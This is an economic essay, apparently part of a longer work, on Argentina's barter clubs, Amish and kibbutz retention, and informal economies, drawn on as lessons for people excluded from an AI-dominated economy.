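Argentina's barter clubs, the largest modern attempt by people short of money to trade among themselves, began on 1 May 1995 in Bernal, a suburb of Buenos Aires. By early 2002 they had perhaps 2.5 million members, but about half of the clubs closed before the end of that year. Despite the name, members mostly paid each other with printed notes called créditos.

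In 1991 the government fixed the peso at one US dollar, which ended years of very high inflation but tied the supply of pesos to the number of dollars coming into the country. When investors withdrew their dollars in 1995, unemployment rose from a normal level of around 5% to above 18%. A longer recession followed, and output fell by 20% between 1998 and 2002, according to Georgina Gómez's *Varieties of money and currency circuits in Argentina (2000-2002)* (2016). Many of the people who lost their incomes were teachers, shopkeepers, bank clerks and skilled workers, who still had their homes, tools and skills.

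### A market day

The founders belonged to an environmental group that promoted urban vegetable gardens. Gómez and de Wit report in *Contestations and Contradictions in the Argentine Redes de Trueque* that neighbours had begun to make jam from surplus fruit and swap it, and soon added home-made toiletries. They wrote down each trade in a notebook, the simplest form of mutual credit. By 1996 three groups were trading with one another and the bookkeeping took too long, so the founders printed notes. One crédito was nominally worth one peso.

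*Petty Capitalism, Perfecting Capitalism or Post-Capitalism?* (Powell, 2002) describes the clubs in August and September 2001, a few months before their peak. Most met once a week for two to five hours, in a school, a church or a factory. Members paid a small entrance fee, laid out their goods, and spent what they earned at other people's tables. They sold vegetables, bread, clothes, crafts and surplus stock from local factories. They also offered services on notice boards, and the services available across the clubs ranged from plumbing and dentistry to car insurance. Organisers wanted members to charge the whole price in créditos, but made an exception for services that required materials from ordinary shops.

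One woman told Gómez and de Wit that she baked croissants for the market in Bernal and could buy a week's vegetables with the proceeds. Powell met another whose husband's factory paid part of his wages in toilet paper. She sold it for créditos, which she used to buy fruit and vegetables.

In a survey from 2000 that Gómez and de Wit cite, 81% of members had at least finished secondary school. About 44% were unemployed, and another 24% had insecure jobs. One founder estimated that about 70% of members were women.

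New members usually received 50 créditos to start trading. Most clubs treated these as a one-off gift, but one in the Flores district of Buenos Aires kept careful records to make sure everyone paid them back. The founders' network, the Red Global de Trueque (RGT), charged new clubs two pesos per member for a starter kit that included the notes. It paid its full-time staff several hundred créditos a month. One founder wanted to give every member more notes each year, as a kind of basic income.

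### How many people joined

Nobody kept a national register, so all the membership figures are estimates. The peak estimate comes from Nueva Mayoría, a research centre in Buenos Aires. Gómez, in *Governance and sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems*, cites it as 2.5 million households in one place and 2.5 million participants in another. Participants would have made up about 7% of the population, while 2.5 million households would have included about a quarter of it. Gómez (2009), in *Argentina's Parallel Currency*, uses the participant figure, which is much more plausible.

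| Date | Members | Clubs | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1995 | 20 to 30 | 1 | Powell; Gómez and de Wit |
| 1996 | Hundreds | 3 | Gómez and de Wit |
| Early 2001 | 400,000 | No estimate | Powell |
| Late 2001 | 1 million | Over 800 | Powell |
| April 2002 | 2.5 million | About 5,000 | Gómez |
| December 2002 | No estimate | About 2,500 | Gómez |
| July 2003 | No estimate | About 1,000 | Gómez |
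| Late 2004 | No estimate | About 700 | Gómez |
| December 2006 | No estimate | About 300 | Gómez |

Even 2.5 million may be an overestimate, because organisers probably counted some people more than once. Almost half of the people Powell surveyed were shopping at a club other than their own.

### What the clubs added to household income

Powell surveyed 129 people at six clubs. In a typical week, they went to three or four markets and earned between 50 and 100 créditos. They used créditos for 11 to 25% of their household spending. Powell concluded that the clubs gave members the equivalent of a minimum-wage job. He also estimated yearly trade at over a billion dollars by multiplying 50 créditos a week by 52 weeks and 400,000 members.

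Both conclusions are probably too generous. Someone who goes to four markets a week is four times as likely to meet a researcher as someone who goes to one, so the survey would have over-represented the most active members. Powell also counted a crédito as a dollar, although he noticed that club prices were generally higher than shop prices and heard that in some clubs a crédito was worth only half or a third of a peso. At half a peso, weekly earnings of 50 to 100 créditos come to roughly $110 to $220 a month, some of which members spent on ingredients.

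A study that Powell cites found that over half of the clubs' activity was resale. If a member buys oil in a supermarket and sells it for créditos, the club's turnover rises but the country produces no more. Colacelli and Blackburn (2009), in *Secondary currency*, tried to measure the real gain with their own surveys from 2002 and 2003. They estimate that people who used créditos gained more than 15% of the average Argentine's monthly income, and that the trade, excluding used goods, raised GDP by 0.6%. Relative to the economy, that is at least three times as large as the Swiss WIR in 2013.

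The gain was large for a scheme that cost taxpayers almost nothing, but the clubs didn't come close to feeding and housing their members. The typical household still needed pesos for at least three-quarters of what it bought, including rent, electricity and bus fares. But one woman did up to two-thirds of her household's spending through barter, and the mayor of Calchaquí, in Santa Fe province, said that 300 families in his district lived on the clubs.

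### Food and the pesos to buy it

In December 2001 the government limited cash withdrawals from banks, and in January it gave up the fixed exchange rate. People with no cash rushed to join the clubs. The RGT's leaders were receiving 5,000 applications a day, according to Gómez, and the number of clubs rose about sixfold in eight months.

Many of the new members had been poor for a long time and had no savings, tools or ingredients. They offered cleaning, gardening and second-hand clothes from charities, but they mostly needed food. Few people in a poor neighbourhood wanted to hire a cleaner. Electricians and plumbers were in demand, but nobody had pesos for wire or spare parts.

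Much of the food came from members who still had some pesos. They bought flour to bake with or resold supermarket groceries. Reselling broke the clubs' rules, but organisers tolerated it because people were desperate. Suppose 20 of a club's 100 members each bring in food worth 10 pesos a week. That makes 200 pesos' worth, or 2 pesos' worth per member. If 150 people without pesos join, there is only 0.8 pesos' worth per member, however many créditos members hold.

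The shortage began before the trouble with the notes. In 2001 a woman selling light fittings at a small club in an aluminium factory told Powell that she could get nothing useful there, so she spent her créditos at a larger club that had vegetables. Later, small independent clubs with sound notes were short of food too. The evidence therefore favours the view in *Les « clubs de troc » argentins* (Ould-Ahmed, 2010) that the crédito economy depended on the peso economy.

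### Too many notes

In one club, a litre of cooking oil cost 1 crédito in December 2001 and 3,500 a year later. Peso prices rose by about 40% on average over the same period. The standard way to analyse such a rise is the equation

M × V = P × T

where M is the number of notes in circulation, V is how often each one changes hands in a year, P is the average price and T is the quantity of goods sold. Prices rise if there are more notes, if people spend them faster, or if there is less to buy.

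The gifts to new members can explain only a little of the rise in prices. When membership grows from 1 million to 2.5 million and everyone gets 50 créditos, the number of notes grows 2.5-fold. If the newcomers bring nothing to sell, prices also rise 2.5-fold.

Forgery had a much larger effect. In the second quarter of 2002, people began selling packs of forged notes near the entrances of large clubs, and many members found it easier to buy a pack than to produce something. In October the RGT's leaders estimated that 90% of their notes in circulation were forged, which implies a tenfold increase in the number of notes. Combined with the gifts to newcomers, that would raise prices about 25-fold.

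For oil to become 3,500 times as expensive, other causes must have raised its price by a further factor of 140. Organisers had printed notes to pay for wages, building repairs and presents to friends and local politicians. Members also had good reason to spend notes before they lost more value, and to stop bringing food that they could sell for pesos. Oil was one of the scarcest goods, so its price probably rose more than most. We can't work out how much each cause contributed from one price in one club, but it suggests that forgery was not the only serious one.

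An organiser interviewed by the news agency IPS gave a similar account. He said many newcomers took their 50 créditos, produced nothing, and left when state support became available, but their notes stayed in circulation. He thought the clubs could have coped with this if there had been no forgeries.

The RGT recalled all its notes to weed out the forgeries, but this made matters worse. It replaced only part of each member's genuine holdings, up to 60,000 créditos, which would have bought about 17 litres of oil at the December price. Members with large balances lost most of them, and many of the volunteers who ran clubs gave up.

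Other unofficial money survived the same crisis. A dozen provinces that were short of pesos paid their employees partly in small-denomination bonds, which people used as cash. By October 2002 these bonds equalled a third of the central bank's own money. Gómez's 2016 paper explains that they kept their value because pesos were so scarce, the bonds paid interest, and people could use them to pay provincial taxes. Créditos paid no interest, and only a few towns accepted them for taxes. In Venado Tuerto, for example, residents could pay up to 30% of their local taxes in the local club's notes.

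### Rival networks

The organisers had split in 1999 and 2000. Critics within the movement accused the RGT of selling notes for cash and printing too many, and formed the Red de Trueque Solidario (RTS), an alliance of regional groups. At first the split was only a nuisance for most members, who found that some clubs refused other networks' notes. But when forgers counterfeited the largest currency, the movement had no common body to respond, and the public lost confidence in all the networks.

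Gómez compares how the networks were run and what became of them.

| Network | Share of members, early 2002 | How it was run | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RGT | 56% | Central notes, hardly any checks on clubs | Fell apart first |
| Western Zone | 19% | Central notes, one strong leader and paid staff | Shrank least of the networks |
| RTS | 18% | Local and regional notes, decisions by consensus | Broke up |
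| Independent clubs | 7% | Each club made its own rules | Some lasted, but stayed small |

According to Saiag (2013), what mattered most was who issued the notes. Until 2000 the movement had a federal model, which the RGT and the Western Zone then challenged by centralising the issue of notes. People could spend a national note anywhere, which made it convenient but also worth forging. This explains much of what happened to the RGT. But the Western Zone also had centralised notes and came through the crisis better than the RTS, so central issue can't have been fatal by itself.

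The Western Zone's leader, Fernando Sampayo, was a former businessman. His staff registered and checked new members before giving them any notes. He traded at clubs incognito to see whether they followed the rules. Forgers copied his notes too, but he replaced them quickly.

He was also the only leader to organise a large supply of food. One mill that owed local taxes paid them in flour. The municipality passed the flour to the Western Zone, whose members maintained public spaces or baked bread for schools in return, and sold the rest in the clubs. Sampayo's mechanics built five working trucks from broken municipal ones, much as the Oakland exchange had rebuilt its trucks from scrap. In return, they let local governments use the trucks for ten hours a week.

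Sampayo's record is the best evidence that the clubs could have dealt with both forgery and food shortages. It is not conclusive, because the Western Zone differed from the others in many ways and depended heavily on one very capable man. Even his network lost many members, and he died in 2010 without a successor.

### Income support and recovery

In May 2002 the government began paying 150 pesos a month, then worth about $45, to unemployed heads of household with children at school. Nearly 2 million people received it in the first year. Like the American cooperatives of the 1930s, the clubs lost members once public support offered an alternative, though Gómez thinks this happened gradually. Some recipients bought groceries with the money to resell in the clubs, and others spent it on forged notes.

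Jobs came back mostly from 2003, after more than half of the clubs had closed, so the economic recovery didn't start the collapse. But it helps explain why the clubs didn't revive. Colacelli and Blackburn find that people are more willing to accept a second currency when national money is scarce. Carlos Fazio, the economy ministry official who dealt with the clubs, told Powell in 2001 that they would lose momentum if the economy improved.

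The evidence suggests that the shortage of food left the clubs fragile, forgery brought them down quickly, and the return of pesos removed most people's reason to rebuild them. People shut out of an AI-dominated economy would face a different mix of problems. No recovery would draw members away, and a digital ledger would be much harder to forge than a printed note, but members would have no wages to buy flour.

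### The clubs that lasted

Many of the survivors were small clubs whose members already knew each other from a school, a church or a neighbourhood. Cheating was harder there and running costs were low. A member of one such club in a slum explained why people behaved well: "we are all poor, what can we squeeze out of each other?"

At Feria Rouchon, a market in a flood-prone slum, 200 to 300 people traded every day using worn notes left over from any of the networks. There was no issuer to print too many, and forging notes for a single slum market was hardly worth the trouble. In *¿ Qué trajiste hoy ?*, Schaer (2007) studied two surviving clubs in Buenos Aires, where nearly all the members were women and some swapped goods without notes.

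These clubs did little for household incomes because they had so little to sell. Gómez found that members often preferred the larger markets, which were chaotic but stocked most necessities. The small clubs that did best had help from donors or local government. Others brought in food on their own. Parents at a school for children with disabilities ran a grocery shop that used a common fund to buy supplies and sold them for both pesos and créditos.

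The clubs as a whole did not last beyond a generation. They grew for seven years and had almost disappeared from view by 2010, although some markets on the edges of Buenos Aires still used créditos in 2009.

The clubs did better on the test of operating without outside subsidy. The city of Buenos Aires paid modest salaries to organisers from January 1998 to June 2000, and the economy ministry signed a six-month support agreement with the RGT in late 2000. These sums were small compared with the value of the trade, and membership rose fastest after this support had ended. But members relied on wages, pensions and savings in pesos to supply the clubs with ingredients. The members' own money wasn't a subsidy, but people without outside income wouldn't have had it.

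### Revivals up to 2026

Barter markets reappeared in 2018, when the peso lost about half its value against the dollar. Organisers arranged many of them through Facebook. The markets returned in 2026 as wages fell behind prices. Perfil's *Vuelve el club del trueque para llegar a fin de mes* (2026) reports that more families, pensioners and even shopkeepers are using neighbourhood clubs, organised networks and mobile apps. No national count exists to compare with 2002, and the clubs described in the press are small.

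One club opened on 8 August in Pilar, north-west of Buenos Aires, on a sports court belonging to a residents' association that already ran soup kitchens. More than 25 people signed up within hours, according to 4SEMANAS's *A casi 25 años de la crisis de 2001, volvió el trueque* (2026). Members post what they have and what they need in a WhatsApp group, then swap directly, though they can also sell for pesos. Libres del Sur, a political organisation, had promoted neighbourhood meetings in July about the food emergency and the closure of local shops. One of its leaders says the residents proposed the club. El Ancasti's *El trueque vuelve a escena ante las dificultades* (2026) links the revival to household debt, which 43% of people say prevents them from buying food.

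Direct swaps use no notes that could be forged or over-issued, but they don't increase the amount of food available to trade. People bring clothes, furniture, household objects and services, according to Perfil. In Greater Buenos Aires, people are joining to get meat, cooking oil and dairy products, according to Página 12's *Clubes de trueque en medio de la crisis alimentaria* (2026).

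## Keeping members and trade inside the group

Few Argentines rebuilt their barter clubs once pesos became easier to earn. Members of a separate economy beside an AI-dominated one would also be tempted to trade outside it, because they would want machine-made goods and some might still find outside work. Would they have to agree not to buy from the AI-dominated economy, or would the two economies stay separate without such an agreement?

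### What a group can afford from outside

A group's purchases from outside have to fit a budget:

M ≤ X + T + R + D

M is what the group buys from outside in a year, X is what it sells outside, T is the transfers and gifts it receives, R is its income from outside assets such as shares, and D is what it raises by borrowing, spending savings or selling property.

If the four terms on the right are zero, M is zero too, so people with nothing to sell and no outside income don't need a pact. AI firms might still give away some things, perhaps software or medical advice that costs almost nothing to copy. These gifts would put a few teachers and nurses inside the group out of work, but would probably help more people than they hurt.

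A pact matters only for members who have some outside money.

### Twenty pensions in a village

Suppose a village has 100 households. Twenty each receive a pension of $100 a week from outside, and the other eighty have no outside income. The eighty sell food to the pensioners at $10 a basket. Then an automated shop opens nearby and sells the same basket for $5.

| | Pensioners buy from neighbours | Pensioners buy from the shop, neighbours sit idle | Pensioners buy from the shop, neighbours feed one another |
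| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baskets per pensioner household | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Baskets per neighbour household | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Baskets for the whole village | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Money spent at the shop | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

In the first column, the neighbours earn $25 per household and spend it at the shop. In the last column, they eat the 200 baskets they used to sell.

Economists call spending that leaves a group "leakage." The bottom row is the same throughout because the village has $2,000 a week of outside money and can use it only to buy things from outside. A "buy local" rule changes who gets to spend that money at the shop, but the money still eventually leaves the village.

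The shop doubles what the pensioners can buy and takes away the neighbours' only customers with cash. If the neighbours can work for one another instead, the village as a whole is no poorer than it was under the rule. But the neighbours are worse off, and they no longer have any money for medicine or pump parts, which they can't make.

They could match the shop's price, and some would, to pay for medicine. But the shop's price may keep falling. At 50 cents a basket, selling 200 baskets a week would earn the eighty households $100, or $1.25 per household.

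A rule against using the shop therefore works like a tax on the pensioners, who give up half of what their money could buy. It restricts only them, since nobody else has money to spend there. It would be hard to enforce against people who can order a delivery or move away.

Spending outside the village does further damage if the village uses dollars for its internal trade. If people spend 20 cents of every dollar outside, each pension dollar pays for $4 of trade among neighbours before it has all left the village. If they spend 80 cents outside, it pays for only 25 cents of trade. A mutual credit ledger avoids this problem because credits don't disappear when somebody shops elsewhere. However, many users of local currencies have gone back to national money when they could get it.

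### Who leaves

Members can take their labour outside the group as well as their money. They stay only if life inside is worth at least as much to them as what they could get by leaving, so the most employable members have the strongest reason to leave.

*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) models the choice to stay or leave for members of kibbutzim, Israeli communities that traditionally shared all income equally. People join when they are young and don't know how productive they will be. Suppose half will be able to produce 10 units a day and half only 4. Equal sharing gives everyone 7, which is good insurance against ending up in the less productive half. But those who can produce 10 could leave and keep all of it.

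Shared wealth can keep high earners in the community. If the community owns assets that provide another 3 units per member, and leavers forfeit their share, everyone gets 10 and nobody gains by leaving. With assets worth only 1 unit per member, equal shares would be 8, so the high earners would leave. The community can keep them by paying them 10 each, which leaves 6 for each low earner. If it insists on equal shares and lets them leave, the low earners keep all the assets and still end up with 6 each.

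In the exclusion scenario, the AI-dominated economy offers most people close to nothing. Someone who can make 10 units inside and earn 0 outside has no reason to leave, even if the group shares everything and owns no assets at all. Exit is therefore a smaller problem under complete exclusion than under partial exclusion, when AI firms still hire a few people. If those few are electricians and surgeons, the group loses the members it would find hardest to replace. (The Oakland exchange lost its younger members this way.)

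### How the Amish keep their children

The Old Order Amish have kept their members better than almost any other group that lives apart by choice. Their population in North America reached 421,200 in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. In the year before that count, they founded 43 settlements and none dissolved. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults.

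The birth rate matters as much as the share of children who stay. With five children per couple, a group would hold steady even if only two in five stayed. At the US average of about 1.6, it shrinks even if every child stays, unless outsiders join. Outsiders rarely become Amish. Amish America's *Study*, an article about recent research, reports 154 converts in nearly a century, not counting people from closely related churches.

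Retention has not always been so high. Greksa and Korbin (2002) found from a church directory that in the Geauga settlement in Ohio, about 30% of the children born around 1930 left the church, but only about 5% of those born in the mid-1960s did. Departures fell even though most men there had meanwhile moved from farming to wage labour, and a job among outsiders might be expected to make leaving easier. In the Lancaster settlement in Pennsylvania, the move away from farms went with more departures.

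Strict groups seem to lose fewer children than lenient ones. *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, a press report reposted by MAP Ministry, puts losses at under 6% among the most traditional families and about half among the most progressive. The sociologist Donald Kraybill argues that progressive families already live much like neighbouring churches that allow cars, so leaving is a smaller change for their children. That makes sense, but families with doubts may also move to lenient groups first, and their children would then be more likely to leave whatever the rules were.

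Leaving is also hard because a typical 35-year-old has around 250 close relatives in the community, counting in-laws and first cousins, and no schooling past the eighth grade.

### What the Amish sell

The Amish are a much weaker example of economic separation. Until the 1960s most of them lived on family farms, but by 2009 over half of households got most of their income from other work (Kraybill, Nolt and Wesner, *Amish enterprise*, 2010). Horse-powered farms could not compete with mechanised ones, and many young couples couldn't raise the money for land, cattle and equipment, while a workshop cost far less to start. In some communities, fewer than one household in ten now lives mainly from farming (Elizabethtown College, *Occupations*).

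Kraybill and his co-authors counted about 9,000 Amish firms with sales of at least $10,000 a year. Roughly a third sold mainly to other Amish, a third only to outsiders, and the rest to both. This split is approximate because it comes from interviews with 161 owners whom the researchers chose by judgement. It also counts firms rather than sales, and one construction company that builds shops for outsiders may have higher sales than a dozen harness makers combined.

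Amish and similar farmers also sell to outsiders through nearly 100 wholesale produce auctions they have set up, with combined sales of over $150 million, according to Penn State Extension's *Working with Plain Sect Growers*. Tourism is a $1.5 billion business in Lancaster County, and many Amish and Mennonite women there run firms that cater mainly to visitors (Graybill 2009, *Amish Women, Business Sense*). In northern Indiana, many Amish men work in factories that assemble recreational vehicles. When sales of those vehicles collapsed in 2008 and 2009, unemployment in the area rose to nearly 20%.

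The Amish have a large X in the budget above, and they use it to buy steel, diesel engines and more land. Cheap farmland is one of the main reasons they found new settlements. Without outside customers, a population that doubles about every 20 years would soon run out of land for its children.

### Rules about use

Amish churches let members buy from outsiders. Their rules, which vary from group to group, mostly concern what members may own and use. Members may not own cars or computers or connect to the public grid. But most groups let business owners hire outside drivers, and some firms pay outsiders to handle their payroll or run a website. Owners also buy factory-made saws and replace the electric motors with hydraulic or air-powered ones.

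These rules happen to protect trade inside the group. If everyone must drive a buggy, somebody has to build buggies, and few outside manufacturers do. So the church doesn't have to ask families to pay a neighbour twice the shop price for the same thing, as the village in the example would. Requiring goods that few outsiders make may be the most useful idea for other groups to borrow, but it would work only while AI firms found the market too small to serve, since robots could presumably build good buggies too.

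Churches also limit how large a firm can grow. In conservative groups the informal cap is five or six employees, and in more open groups, more than 30 is considered too many. Leaders have made owners sell businesses that got too big. They fear, with some reason, that rich owners will upset the balance of power. Sales pay for Amish separation but also weaken it. Kraybill and colleagues describe a class system emerging among owners, farmers and labourers, and report that new technology usually enters through the workshops and then spreads to homes.

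Amish church members get substantial help in return for obeying the church's rules. The church community covers medical bills, cares for the old and rebuilds burnt barns. If a member's firm is failing, three trustees may take over its finances. Fewer than 10% of Amish firms fail in their first five years, compared with about half of small US firms.

### Exemptions from the law

The Amish also depend on a government that makes exceptions for them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school beyond the eighth grade. The state had fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their 14- and 15-year-old children out of school.

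The ruling rested on religion. The Court stressed that the Amish had lived by their beliefs for nearly three centuries, and said that a purely philosophical rejection of modern society, like Henry David Thoreau's at Walden Pond, would not have been enough. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had not considered what two of the three children wanted. He pointed out that a child who left school at 14 might later find many occupations closed.

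The Amish regard Social Security as insurance, which they believe shows a lack of trust in God and in one another. In 1961, tax officials seized three workhorses from an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused to pay. Congress exempted self-employed members of churches with such beliefs in 1965. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that an Amish employer still had to pay the tax for his Amish workers, and in 1988 Congress extended the exemption to such workers. The exemption now saves a self-employed carpenter who earns $40,000 about $5,700 a year, though he gives up the benefits. Some states also exempt Amish employers from compulsory insurance against injuries at work.

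To qualify for the Social Security exemption, a religious group must have existed continuously since the end of 1950 and have looked after its own dependent members. A new community of people who had lost their jobs to AI would fail the first condition even if it met the second. The Amish, who qualify, still pay income and property taxes.

### How the kibbutzim gave up equal pay

The kibbutzim had less need for exemptions because their founders helped build the state. The first kibbutz was founded in 1910, and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. By 1995 there were 268, with 120,000 members in total, or 2.6% of Israel's Jewish population. They began as farms and later built factories, and for decades the members of each kibbutz shared its income equally.

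Kibbutz members were free to leave, but they owned nothing to take with them. As Abramitzky puts it in Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house." For many years kibbutzim also discouraged young people from taking the national school-leaving exam or going to university. This made leaving harder, but it also meant kibbutzim had fewer doctors and engineers. People completely shut out of an AI-dominated economy wouldn't face this dilemma, because a medical degree would be as useful as ever within the group but have no value outside it.

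The system came under strain in 1985. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily to enlarge homes and factories while high inflation was reducing the real value of their debts. When the government stopped inflation, interest rates rose sharply and many kibbutzim could not repay. They had always guaranteed one another's debts, but new regulations ended this. Each kibbutz then had to live on its own wealth, which depended largely on when it had borrowed.

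Over 20% of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995. Abramitzky (2009), in *The effect of redistribution on migration*, finds that the leavers were more skilled than both the members who stayed and the people who moved away from other rural areas. The second comparison matters because educated people leave the countryside everywhere. *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, published by the Bank of Israel, warns against generalising from these twelve years to the movement's whole history. The period was unusual because a debt crisis was followed by a technology boom that raised skilled pay in the cities.

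In his study of 184 kibbutzim, Abramitzky also tests which factors helped them keep sharing equally. A one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised a kibbutz's estimated chance of keeping full equality from 14% to 26%. Commitment to socialism also helped, but it explained less than wealth did and had no clear effect on how many people left. The number of members made no difference to equality.

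The result about wealth is persuasive because luck had a lot to do with which kibbutzim ended up rich. The result about ideology is weaker. Abramitzky measures ideology by which movement a kibbutz belonged to and how its members voted, and such rough measures tend to understate a cause's importance. He also compares more socialist kibbutzim with less socialist ones, none of which were founded by strangers who shared only a misfortune.

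Equal sharing is still declining among kibbutzim. At the end of 2025, only 33 kibbutzim (12.5%) were still wholly or partly collective, down from 39 five years earlier, according to *קיבוצים שיתופיים ושיזוריים*, a University of Haifa survey (Getz and Goldemberg, 2026). Four of the 33 have decided to change, and eight more are discussing it. Seven are hybrids, in which new members keep differing incomes while older members can go on sharing equally. Since nobody new can join the equal-sharing group, it will disappear as its members die. Even among the 33, three-quarters allow private cars.

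But the kibbutzim have recovered. The Forward's *Kibbutz Culture Changes — and Kids Come Back* reports that their population grew from about 115,700 in 2001 to 155,455, with most of the growth after 2008. They survived largely by becoming less separate. Members increasingly work outside the kibbutz, according to The Jerusalem Post, and the farms rely on hired and migrant labour.

### The Hutterites

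The Hutterites show that common property can last without this loosening. Like the Amish, they descend from sixteenth-century Anabaptists, but the colony owns everything. Around 2010, North America had about 450 colonies of roughly 100 people each. When a colony grows too large, it buys land and splits in two.

People who leave a Hutterite colony forfeit even more than those who left a kibbutz, and courts have upheld this. A Manitoba colony expelled men for joining another church, and Canada's Supreme Court ruled in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) that they had no claim to any of the colony's property.

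Faith seems to be a large part of why the Hutterites have kept common property, since the largely secular kibbutzim had it too and mostly gave it up. But faith has not always been enough, and the Hutterites abandoned shared ownership twice, for decades at a time, before they emigrated from Europe. They are also far from self-sufficient, since they farm with large modern machines and pay for them by selling grain, pigs and eggs to outsiders.

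### People with nothing in common but exclusion

People shut out of an AI-dominated economy would need less discipline than any of these groups. An Amish teenager can get a job in town and a kibbutz engineer can move to Tel Aviv, so their communities have to offer something better. If the AI economy offered neither jobs nor affordable goods, members would stay and trade with one another. Shared belief would still help them trust each other and care for the sick, but the group wouldn't need it to stop people leaving.

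However, this is true only once exclusion is complete, and exclusion would probably happen slowly. For years, some members would still have savings to spend outside or skills that AI firms wanted. By the time separation happened by itself, the group's best mechanics could have left and its fields could have been sold.

A rule against selling land is therefore more useful than one against buying cheap goods from outside the group. Kibbutz bylaws forbid dividing the common property among members, even if the kibbutz dissolves. A community land trust could adopt a similar rule without requiring equal pay or a shared faith. It would have to turn down very high offers for its land, and if a majority can change the bylaws, they can remove the rule and sell.

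In Abramitzky's model, people agree to share because they don't yet know who will earn a lot and who will earn little. Once they know, the high earners want different terms. Many workers today can't be sure how soon AI will replace them, so they have some reason to pool land or savings now as insurance. That reason weakens as it becomes clearer who will lose work first, and a plumber may already think his job is safer than a translator's.

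Small size is harder to copy. The fully collective kibbutzim average 312 members, and an Amish congregation has 20 to 40 households, so people notice who isn't doing their share of the work. But 300 people can't make their own tractors or antibiotics. The Amish can keep their congregations small because they have 3,285 of them, linked by marriage, newspapers and trade fairs, and because they can buy what they don't make from outsiders.

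## Why informal economies persist

The Amish and the members of kibbutzim together number well under a million, while about two billion people work in informal jobs, often in the same cities as firms many times more productive than theirs. Much of this work belongs to the informal sector, meaning legal activity that is largely unregistered, untaxed and outside labour law, such as street stalls, backyard workshops and small farms. Unlike the Amish and kibbutz members, people in this sector need no pact or shared faith to keep them there. The sector is the largest existing example of people with little access to modern firms making and selling things to one another, and it has lasted for generations.

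Informal jobs employed 57.9% of the world's workers in 2025, compared with 57.4% in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the International Labour Organization, the source of these figures, expects 2.1 billion informal workers in 2026.

| Region | Workers in informal jobs, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
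| Sub-Saharan Africa | 87.6% |
| Southern Asia | 85.6% |
| Northern Africa | 62.7% |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 53.9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 51.2% |
| Central Asia | 40.4% |
| Western Asia | 38.5% |
| Northern America and Europe | 8.1% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 1.4% |

These figures count everyone whose job lacks basic social or legal protection, as Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) explains. They therefore include people who are hardly part of a separate economy, such as a cleaner who works for a bank without a contract.

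### Crowded farms and street traders

In 1954 the economist W. Arthur Lewis explained how a poor traditional economy could exist beside a modern one. Suppose ten relatives on a small farm produce 50 units of food a year and share it equally, so each gets 5. The farm is so crowded that nine of them could produce nearly as much. A factory can hire the tenth for slightly more than 5, say 6. As long as there are crowded farms to recruit from, the factory can keep hiring at 6. Its owners use the profits to build more factories, until the spare workers run out and wages rise everywhere.

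In this model, the traditional sector survives because there are still few factories, and it shrinks as factories hire its workers. An AI-dominated economy could grow without hiring anyone, which would leave the traditional sector's farms as crowded as before.

Even when factories do hire, informal work declines slowly. *Informality and Development* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2014) uses data from 68 countries to estimate how self-employment, its stand-in for informal work, changes with economic growth. In a country where half the workforce is self-employed and income per person doubles every ten years, self-employment would take about 60 years to fall to 20%, the level in rich countries, or 105 years if the labour force also grew by 2% a year. Peru's economy roughly doubled between 1990 and 2012, but its labour force grew so fast that the share of workers in formal jobs fell. The incomes of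 self-employed Peruvians did not rise. In sub-Saharan Africa today, decent jobs are similarly not keeping pace with population growth (UN News, 2026).

The term "informal" comes from the anthropologist Keith Hart, who lived in Nima, a slum in Accra, Ghana, from 1965 to 1968. Development economists at the time considered the urban poor unemployed. In *IE + IT = ED?*, an essay on his website, The Memory Bank, Hart recalls telling a conference in 1971 that Accra's poor were working, though the work was often casual and the pay low and erratic. The International Labour Organization took up the idea so quickly that its report applying it to Kenya came out before Hart's own article.

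In *Formal Bureaucracy and the Emergent Forms of the Informal Economy*, Hart (2005) describes how nearly everyone in Nima tried to combine wages with informal income. A married man might spend his wage on rent and a sack of rice, then hustle until the next payday. Hart therefore did not think of formal and informal workers as two groups, and he objects to the word "sector" because it suggests that the two kinds of work happen in different places. The informal activities that look most like a separate economy, such as peasant farming, do simply run alongside the official one, but he thinks it is a stretch to call them informal.

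### Four explanations

Economists disagree about why so many people work informally, and each explanation implies something different about whether informal work could survive alone.

On one view, informal economies persist because there are too few formal jobs. Minimum wages or other rigidities keep formal pay above what many people would accept, so employers hire fewer people. In a model that John Harris and Michael Todaro published in 1970, people keep moving to the city until the chance of getting a formal job no longer justifies the move. If a farm worker earns 4 a day and a formal job pays 12, moving is worthwhile as long as that chance is better than one in three. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) notes that most workers in very poor countries cannot afford to stay unemployed, so those who don't get formal jobs take informal work.

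The other three explanations concern firms. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued that costly, slow registration holds informal business owners back, and that they would thrive if governments made it easier. Other economists think that many informal firms could afford to register but make more money by evading taxes and labour rules. La Porta and Shleifer think that most informal firms produce too little to survive if they had to follow the rules.

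| Explanation | Effect of cheaper registration | Effect of stricter enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few formal jobs | Little | More people without work |
| Costly registration | Many firms register and grow | Some firms register, others close |
| Tax evasion | Little | Firms register and survive |
| Low productivity | Little | Firms close |

### How large the productivity gap is

La Porta and Shleifer use World Bank surveys of firms such as shoe factories and furniture makers. The average formal firm employs 126 people, and the average informal one employs 4. On average, a worker in an informal firm adds about 20% as much value as a worker in a formal one, with country averages ranging from 1% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to 70% in Cape Verde. Firm size explains little of this gap, because it is nearly as wide between informal firms and small formal ones. The surveys leave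 out street sellers, who produce even less.

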